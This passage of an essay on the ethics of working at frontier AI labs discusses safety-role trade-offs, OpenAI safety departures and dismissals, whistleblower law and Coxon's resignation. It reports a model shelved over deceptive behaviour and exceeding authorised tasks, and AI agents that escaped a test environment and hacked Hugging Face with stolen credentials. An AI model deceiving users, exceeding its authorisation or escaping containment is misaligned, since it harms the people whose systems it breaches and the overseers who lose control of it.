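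Ellen complained that too few people read this advice. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and an earlier version let readers go straight from a lab's listing to the application page. Ellen had asked for a warning beside each listing, and objected to several that seemed to have little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours removed one of these, but replied that it thought working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

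In another online debate about Anthropic, a commenter argued that people who devote their careers to a company have a strong obligation to find out whether it is doing serious harm, and that if they rely on other people's judgement, they are responsible for choosing whom to rely on. The commenter's opponent doubted this obligation existed and thought it sensible to take some risks with one's own judgement. He also thought it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's staff put little pressure on its leaders, because people who worry about AI safety often hold strong opinions for poor reasons.

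The commenter seems right about the obligation, as long as it doesn't require staff to investigate everything. An engineer can sensibly let her leaders decide which model to train next. She has much less reason to take their word that the company keeps its promises, because they have an interest in her believing it. Carlsmith looked into several criticisms of Anthropic, including that some early investors had the impression it would not try to build the most advanced models. But he wrote that he had not examined in detail how the company had revised its policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and it would have been worth doing so before he joined.

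The same obligation applies to someone who joins a lab because Carlsmith, Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours all think it can be right to. Carlsmith used to work for the foundation that Karnofsky co-founded, which is also 80,000 Hours' largest funder. They are open about these connections, which don't make them wrong but do make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

### One safety engineer's estimate

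Suppose a safety engineer is deciding whether to join a lab. She measures each effect of taking the job by how many millionths it adds to or subtracts from the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, one millionth corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths. All her figures are invented, and each allows for what would happen if someone else took the job, worked out in the same way as for George.

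She expects her research to reduce the risk by 10 millionths. As a by-product, it will advance capabilities, which adds 3. Her good reputation will make the lab look safer than it is, which adds 2. She will also give up a job at an independent testing organisation, where she would have reduced the risk by 4. Her best guess at the effect of the role is:

10 − 3 − 2 − 4 = +1

She is unsure of every figure, so she varies them one at a time:

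| | Best guess | Plausible range | Total if only this figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduced by her research | +10 | +2 to +20 | −7 to +11 |
| Capabilities advanced | −3 | −6 to −1 | −2 to +3 |
| Credibility lent to the lab | −2 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +2 |
| Work forgone elsewhere | −4 | −8 to −2 | −3 to +3 |

Any of the four could turn the total negative, including the value of her other job, which Carlsmith kept private in his own case. But her estimate of how much risk her research removes matters most, because it could change the total by 18, while each of the others could change it by at most 6.

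Suppose her estimate of 10 assumes that her method would reduce the risk by 40 millionths if the lab used it, and that there is a 25 per cent chance it will, since using it would delay a release. The downsides add up to 9, so she breaks even if the chance is 9/40, or 22.5 per cent. At 10 per cent the total is −5, and at 50 per cent it is +11. Whether she should join therefore depends mainly on whether the leadership will accept a delay because of what she finds.

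Her critics and defenders would estimate the benefit differently. If Ellen is right that methods of this kind can't work, the benefit is zero and the total is −9. If Karnofsky is right that other labs will copy a measure that isn't burdensome, the benefit might double to 20, making the total +11. But a method that delays a release is burdensome, and labs may be least willing to copy the measures that would help most.

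### Whether a safety role removes complicity

Even on her best guess, the engineer adds 5 millionths to the risk, or 40,000 expected deaths, by advancing capabilities and lending the lab her reputation. She does so in order to remove 10 millionths. The job she gives up doesn't count as a harm, because failing to do good elsewhere is different from causing harm. The benefit is therefore twice the harm, which only just meets 80,000 Hours' rough threshold for harm that is a side effect. If the lab has a 10 per cent chance of using her method, she removes 4 millionths and adds 5, which doesn't meet the threshold.

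There is a better argument for her than this ratio. By her figures, she removes more of a risk that everybody faces than she adds, so each person's chance of surviving goes up. She isn't sacrificing anyone, unlike the surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five others, and a stranger who understood the situation would want her at the lab. But the people exposed to the risk haven't been asked, and she will earn a high salary if her own figures come out positive. She should therefore want the risk she removes to exceed the risk she adds by a comfortable margin, and ideally an estimate from somebody who gains nothing from it.

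She is still complicit under Kutz's principle, because she intentionally does her part in the lab's work, and the lab can't easily release a model without people to test it and shape its behaviour. We can also ask whether safety work makes sense apart from the larger project, as Kutz asked of Miriam's research. A study of how AIs deceive people would still be worth doing if the lab stopped building models, but a description of how Claude should behave would have little use without Claude, and Anthropic uses it to train a product it sells. Carlsmith therefore contributes more directly to making Claude than some of his colleagues in safety do, although his work may also do more good than theirs.

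A capabilities engineer who donates half her salary to safety research offsets her work. Her donation may help the world, but it doesn't make the model she improved less dangerous. A safety engineer whose method works does make that model less dangerous, and if she joined to do that, her work can justify taking part rather than merely offset it. If the model harmed someone despite her efforts, she would still, like George, owe that person an explanation of why she took part.

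Carlsmith gave much of that account in advance, and said that if he came to think he had made a mistake, he would admit it and leave. His justification could lapse, as George's could, so he will need to keep checking that it holds. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs in reducing catastrophic risk to try for other roles. A lab could also keep a safety researcher in her post but stop acting on her findings. In the engineer's example, the benefit of 10 would then fall to zero, while the capabilities she advanced and the credibility she lent would still count against her.

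## OpenAI's safety staff from 2023 to 2026: how much a safety team can change

The safety engineer in the last example could do good only if her lab acted on what she found. For years, OpenAI has paid people to warn it about its own models, and many of them have left, some after complaining that it didn't listen. How much these people could change has varied, and so has how much they can fairly be held responsible for.

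### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years, largely by building an AI about as good at research as a person and giving it the work. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years.

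The promise was vague enough to be read in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023. The team might have expected 20 units every year, or 20 in total over four years, which is 5 a year. If OpenAI's capacity then doubled every year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year, and the team's share would be 2.5 per cent on the first reading and about 0.6 per cent on the second.

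The team seems to have received much less than it expected. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that its budget had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. NBC DFW quoted Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who complained that OpenAI had backed away from the promise even while a non-profit board was nominally in charge.

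Sutskever and Leike left that month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Its leaders said they didn't know when future models would be safe enough to release, and that it was fine if this caused delays.

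Within weeks Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee, Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). He left it that September, after critics asked how a chief executive could oversee himself. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary. Spreading safety work around a company can bring it closer to the people who build the models. But it may also leave nobody whose main job is to object, and Thompson wanted organisations to appoint overseers because people easily neglect a duty that everyone shares.

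### The exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise the company for the rest of his life, or to reveal that the agreement existed. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned, which he estimated made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

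The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox the following month. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Piper then published company documents that contained similar terms and bore his signature. OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

A ban on criticism is harder to defend than an ordinary confidentiality clause. Confidentiality protects information that could hurt somebody if it got out, but a ban on criticism applies even when every fact is already public. A secret ban also misleads people who take the silence of former staff as a good sign. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab is careless. Ten people have recently left, and nobody has complained. If the lab is careful, nobody would. If it is careless,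 each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of saying so, and the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The outsider should then put the chance that the lab is careless at:

0.11 ÷ (0.11 + 1) ≈ 10 per cent

Suppose the lab has made them all sign, so that each has only a 1 per cent chance of speaking out. The chance that all ten stay silent about a careless lab rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, so an outsider who hears nothing should put the chance that the lab is careless at about 47 per cent. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will still put it at 10 per cent. Each person who signs helps to cause this mistake, though someone who would have lost most of her savings by refusing has a reasonable excuse. Kokotajlo's refusal was admirable partly because he couldn't have known that he would keep his shares.

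In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in full. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models and have little obligation to tell anyone, so their staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws help little because those laws focus on illegal acts, and most of the risks were not yet regulated.

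The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism, to tolerate open disagreement, and to set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after these routes had failed.

Casey Newton objected in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the letter called the company reckless without giving many details. This is a fair point about how far readers should have changed their view of OpenAI, but it doesn't count against the signatories' requests, because they were asking for permission to reveal such details. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". A company hotline is useful when the leaders don't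 know about a problem, but much less so when the complaint is about a decision they made.

By August, about 14 of roughly 30 staff working on long-term AI safety had left, by Kokotajlo's count. He told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on AI's long-term risks felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for more powerful AI, also gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving that October.

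### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Safety staff had a clear success in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Press reports relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) said the problem was deceptive behaviour, and The Wall Street Journal added that the model had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

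OpenAI's staff can now name a case in which their leaders cancelled a release because of a test result, so it is hard to argue that safety testing there is only for show.

It is less clear how much more this proves. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so safety and profit favoured roughly the same decision. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after revealing in July that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A better test of the safety staff's influence would be a model that customers would love and that worried only the people who had tested it. Power over releases also can't prevent every harm, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

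David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that labs needed the rigour of a nuclear power plant. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the culture was broken.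 OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson and OpenAI could both be right, since a company may stop one bad model and still work too fast to notice the next. Altman has long defended gradual release by arguing that people find flaws sooner when they use a model. This is a good argument as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. Nuclear engineers can't learn that way, because they may not be able to recover from even one failure. Robinson and OpenAI disagree largely about whether AI has become that kind of technology, and the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for Robinson's view.

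### When the leadership ignores the safety team

Suppose a tester advises against releasing a model, the leadership releases it anyway, and it does serious harm. She is clearly less responsible for the decision than the people who made it, because she used what influence she had to oppose it. Under Thompson's causal criterion, an adviser who argued against a decision did not help to bring it about. The tester may still have contributed to the model itself, for instance by fixing faults that would otherwise have delayed its release.

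This defence is good for the release she opposed, but it weakens as a reason for staying on if her leaders keep overruling her. The first time, she may reasonably expect them to listen next time. After the fifth, she knows roughly how much influence her advice has, and she can no longer justify her part in the lab's work by the influence she hopes to have. Leike had apparently disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he left. That doesn't mean he should have left sooner, because the promise of a fifth of the computing power was worth fighting for. But staying for years after the leaders had shown they wouldn't keep that promise would have been hard to justify.

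The case for saying that her responsibility grows starts from the people outside. Regulators, journalists and customers may relax because a lab has a well-known safety team. Here is an example with invented figures. A lab is about to release a dangerous model. If it had no safety team, outsiders would be suspicious and would have a 30 per cent chance of stopping the release. Because it has one, they have only a 10 per cent chance. The team has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the danger, and the leadership heeds its warnings with probability h. The chance that the dangerous model comes out is then:

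without the team: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

with the team: (1 − 0.8 × h) × 0.9

The chance of a dangerous release is the same with or without the team when h, the share of the team's warnings that the leadership heeds, is about 0.28. If the leadership heeds half the warnings, the chance falls to 54 per cent. If it heeds one in ten, the chance rises to about 83 per cent, and the public would be safer without the team, however skilled and sincere its members are.

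A member of the team who knows it lacks the means to do its job is partly responsible if outsiders are reassured by seeing it on an organisation chart. She could object that she never told anyone to relax, and that the mistake is theirs or the press office's fault. But she is like a lifeguard at a hotel beach who knows that the manager has locked away the rescue boat. Swimmers go further out because they can see her in her chair. She hasn't lied to them, and the manager is more to blame than she is, but she can't sit there all summer and say that nobody asked them to rely on her. She should get the boat back, warn the swimmers or leave the chair. If she leaves without telling anyone about the boat, the next lifeguard will be in the same position.

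So being ignored makes a safety researcher less responsible for the release, but more responsible for the false impression that somebody can prevent it. She can correct that impression without resigning if she is free to tell people how much influence the team has. Leike did this when he wrote about his team's shortage of computing power. Until then, anyone who remembered OpenAI's 2023 announcement might have thought that a fifth of the company's computing power was going to the team's work. A ban on criticism is especially bad for safety staff because it stops them from correcting an impression they helped to create by lending their names.

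Robinson's position was more complicated, because safety reports inform people as well as reassuring them. Readers who are told plainly that a model failed a test have reason to worry. He would be at fault if the reports were misleading, but nothing he has said publicly suggests they were. Even so, a series of accurate reports can give the impression that someone weighed the results carefully before each launch, and Robinson came to think that the pace didn't allow it. That gave him a reason to say so, and the essay was an effective way to do it. Whether he should have spoken earlier depends on when he reached that conclusion.

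The cancelled release gives the staff who remain a better justification for being there, since h is evidently not zero. But a tester who privately thinks a model is dangerous and signs off on it anyway can't as easily use the excuse that nobody would listen, because somebody now has.

### The dismissals of 2026

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI had also brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

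An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures, breaking "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there had been a number of violations of clear policies, but it didn't say what they were or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

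The three gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote online. According to the letter, nobody had handled an investigation like this before, the company was still developing its policies, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. He thought he had to stay in close contact with METR for it to trust the company.

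Balesni had been negotiating safety commitments between AI companies, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

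The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to The Information, a technology news site, or telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard a rumour about a confidential board memo, but said nobody at the company had raised it with them. They feared OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext for restricting METR, although Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. They also thought their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

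These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns, and Korbak says the company objected to how he talked to METR, which could mean what he sent and through which channel. If he passed on something the rules clearly forbade, OpenAI could have had a fair reason to act even though he meant well. If the rules were as unsettled as the letter says, dismissal was a harsh response. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information or its former employees' private affairs. But outsiders can't give it much credit for evidence they haven't seen, and the three aren't neutral either.

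Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could affect how staff behave. An employee who can't tell what her colleagues did wrong will avoid anything that might resemble it, including contact with evaluators that OpenAI officially welcomes. The 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, led to a similar dispute. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him for his security concerns. Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, but they show why a company needs to explain the dismissal of safety staff more fully than the dismissal of accountants.

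### When to obey rules on confidential information

Most confidentiality rules at a frontier lab deserve obedience. They protect customers' data, prevent model theft, and keep training methods from rivals who might use them less carefully. They also satisfy Raz's test of authority fairly well. A researcher who removes the obvious secrets from a document may not realise that a figure she left in lets an expert work out how the lab trained its model. The security staff know more about what spies and competitors have already pieced together, so she is more likely to protect people by following their rule than by trusting her own editing.

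Balesni says he removed sensitive details himself. If he also checked with his managers, as stated in the letter, he did what the rule is meant to ensure. If he had relied on his judgement alone, his good intentions would have been a weaker defence, because a leak does the same harm whatever the motive.

The rules have less authority when they hide wrongdoing or danger from people entitled to know about it. Volkswagen's engineers had no duty to their employer to keep quiet about the defeat device. Likewise, if a lab tells a regulator that a model passed a test and a tester knows that it failed, her contract gives her no good reason to keep quiet. She should still reveal only what is needed to correct the record, which is the result and perhaps the test's method, but not the model's design.

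Who receives the information matters a great deal in these cases. Telling an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and whom the lab invited to investigate, risks much less than telling a journalist and is much closer to what the lab agreed to. A company that asks for an independent investigation can insist on rules about how files are shared, but it can't reasonably expect its staff to conceal what the investigation is about. If the rules are unclear, an employee who has time should ask for a written answer. This protects her and forces somebody senior to decide whether the company wants the evaluator to know.

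### What the law protects

In August 2024 two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked Altman about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers so that they could judge whether the federal government needed to step in. Congress has not passed a law for AI staff since then, but California has, and European rules now cover them as well. The main provisions are:

| | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
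|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
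| New York's general whistleblower law (Labor Law, section 740) | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, normally after trying to tell the employer |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Staff, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or the authorities, and in limited cases the public |
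| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on general whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

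SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in "A Right to Warn", because it protects warnings about dangers that break no law. Such a danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act forbids contracts that prevent covered staff from giving these warnings. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

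None of the American provisions protects someone for talking to an outside evaluator, a rival lab or a newspaper. SB 53 would therefore not cover Korbak's messages to METR, though it might help any of the three who could show that a warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk had contributed to their dismissal. None of the three has publicly said that one did. European law, by contrast, protects someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she has good reason to believe that the danger is imminent. But an engineer in San Francisco who reports a breach to the EU's AI Office probably can't rely on European law to protect her job.

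These laws leave some staff with less excuse for silence. A tester in California who has evidence of a catastrophic danger can now take it to the attorney general with some protection, which Kokotajlo's colleagues could not count on in 2024. A data engineer with the same evidence probably falls outside SB 53, since assessing risk isn't her job, and California's general whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. She can still take it to a colleague on the safety team, who would be covered if he passed it on.

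## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic: leaving or staying when staff know the risk

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone and are building it anyway. Whistleblower laws protect people who reveal something their employer would rather hide, but Coxon revealed very little. Leaders of the AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger since at least 2023, and within a day colleagues who were staying at Anthropic said he was right. Nobody in this dispute can use the excuse that an employee may have when she doesn't know what her company is doing.

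### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also gives Tuesday, but Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives Monday.

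In seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its internal chat system. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

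Coxon talked to many colleagues before he left. He told Time's Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that most agreed the industry was taking serious risks, but that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation". People had accepted the race as a fact and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

Whether it makes sense to accept the AI race depends on the job. A safety researcher can treat its pace as fixed, as an army doctor treats the war as fixed, and still do good by making the models less dangerous. A pretraining researcher can't reason like this, because her work drives that pace. If she says the race would continue without her, she only means that someone else would do her job, which is a much weaker defence.

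Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares in the company, because its staff receive their first shares after six, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He mainly objected to the attempt to build superintelligence at all under these conditions, which a company could be wrong to make even if it followed all its own procedures. "Neither company is acting responsibly" seems too strong, however, if it means that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

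Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't tell readers what to do. Coxon had mentioned agreements between labs and a temporary ban, and he told Booth that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI. But these are requests to companies and governments, and an alarmed reader could do little about them beyond writing to a politician.

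### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, which amounts to more than 800 million expected deaths. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

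Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. According to Marks, researchers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks stays in the hope of making extinction less likely.

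According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. The blogger concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

Marks wrote that the more senior people at AI companies are, the more worried they tend to be. So a junior engineer who trusts her leaders to know more about the danger than she does should become more worried, not reassured. She could still defer to their decision that the risk is worth taking. But that is a judgement about how much risk to impose on other people, and leaders who own large stakes in the company are not well placed to make it.

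Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best is also a weaker defense of the company than it may seem. Trying her best doesn't excuse a surgeon who starts an operation without knowing how to finish it. She would need to add that the patient will otherwise go to a worse surgeon, which is the race argument again.

Marks and Hubinger could be right to stay even if Coxon was right to leave. All three accept roughly the same facts, but Coxon's work made models more powerful, while theirs is meant to make them less dangerous. If the danger is as great as they all think, it is a clearer reason against doing Coxon's old job than against doing theirs. A pretraining researcher who fully agreed with the thread but stayed would be harder to defend.

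### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement signed by many lab employees, appeared on 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon left. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324.

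The open letter had the support of some lab leaders and was not a protest against them. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The request was also modest. The signatories asked for a way to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

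The letter still did some of what Collins asks of people whose group could prevent a harm. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped to establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. An engineer who sees that her chief executive has signed knows that she can raise the subject at work. But she risks little by signing when her boss has signed too, and signing commits nobody to do anything.

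Signing means something different for a leader. Schulman added that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Amodei and Pachocki can do at least part of that, whereas a data engineer can't. According to Nolan, on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. This is consistent with the statement, which said that nobody could realistically slow down alone, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask what the signatories with real power have done since.

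Signing the letter also limits how signatories can defend themselves later. Suppose one of them helps to train a model that escapes human control. She signed a warning about that risk, so she can't claim that it surprised her. To defend her work, she would have to argue that she was right to do it despite the risk.

### What knowledge does to blame

Criminal lawyers distinguish negligence from recklessness. In the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute drew up in 1962, a negligent person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but wasn't, while a reckless person was aware of it and went ahead. Recklessness is generally worse. The risk must be unjustifiable in both cases, so a surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in fifty isn't reckless if the patients would fare worse without it. Knowing about a danger therefore rules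 out ignorance as an excuse, but it doesn't weaken any justification for taking the risk.

In an online debate in 2025, a researcher who works on capabilities at Anthropic gave a justification of this kind. The researcher thought that the work reduced the danger to humanity overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25 per cent. Suppose the work does B units of good if the researcher is right and H units of harm if not. Its expected value is:

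0.75 × B − 0.25 × H

This is positive whenever B is more than a third of H. If the good and the harm are about equal, the work is worth doing by a wide margin. If the harm would be five times as large as the good, the expected value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5 units for every unit of possible good, and the researcher should stop. The researcher therefore can't decide from the 25 per cent alone. Admitting to it is honest, but the researcher also needs estimates of the good and the harm, and a reason why other people should have to bear the risk.

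The researcher was mainly defending colleagues who see no such danger. The researcher argued that most people at AI labs are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to do it. Taking a job there needn't show bad character, because these people don't believe the work has the effects its critics fear.

One critic answered that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. On this view, if you work hard to elect a politician who turns out to be a scoundrel, or for a company that turns out to be a fraud, you should help clean up the mess. This is true, but it concerns the duty to repair harm. So do the critic's legal examples, such as a manufacturer that has to pay for the harm its product causes even though it followed every safety procedure. A lab employee might owe something to the victims of an honest mistake even if nobody should condemn her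 for it.

Whether she deserves blame depends on how she came to make the mistake. The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea, full of emigrants. He doubts that it is safe and knows he should perhaps have it overhauled, at great expense. He tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that he shouldn't suspect honest shipbuilders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the deaths because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. He would have been just as guilty, Clifford argued, if the ship had arrived safely.

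Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI models, describes a similar experience in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), an open letter to researchers at the labs. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the dangers were remote and that other people would deal with them, which he says he needed to believe to go on doing work he loved.

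Clifford's shipowner was negligent because the stakes were high, he had grounds for doubt, he could have checked, and he had something to gain from not checking. All of this applies to senior researchers at a frontier lab. It applies much less to a recruiter or a cook there, who can't easily judge the technical arguments and has little reason to think the lab's experts haven't done so. A senior researcher who examines the arguments carefully and still wrongly concludes that the danger is small has a good excuse, provided she can say which arguments she examined and why they didn't persuade her.

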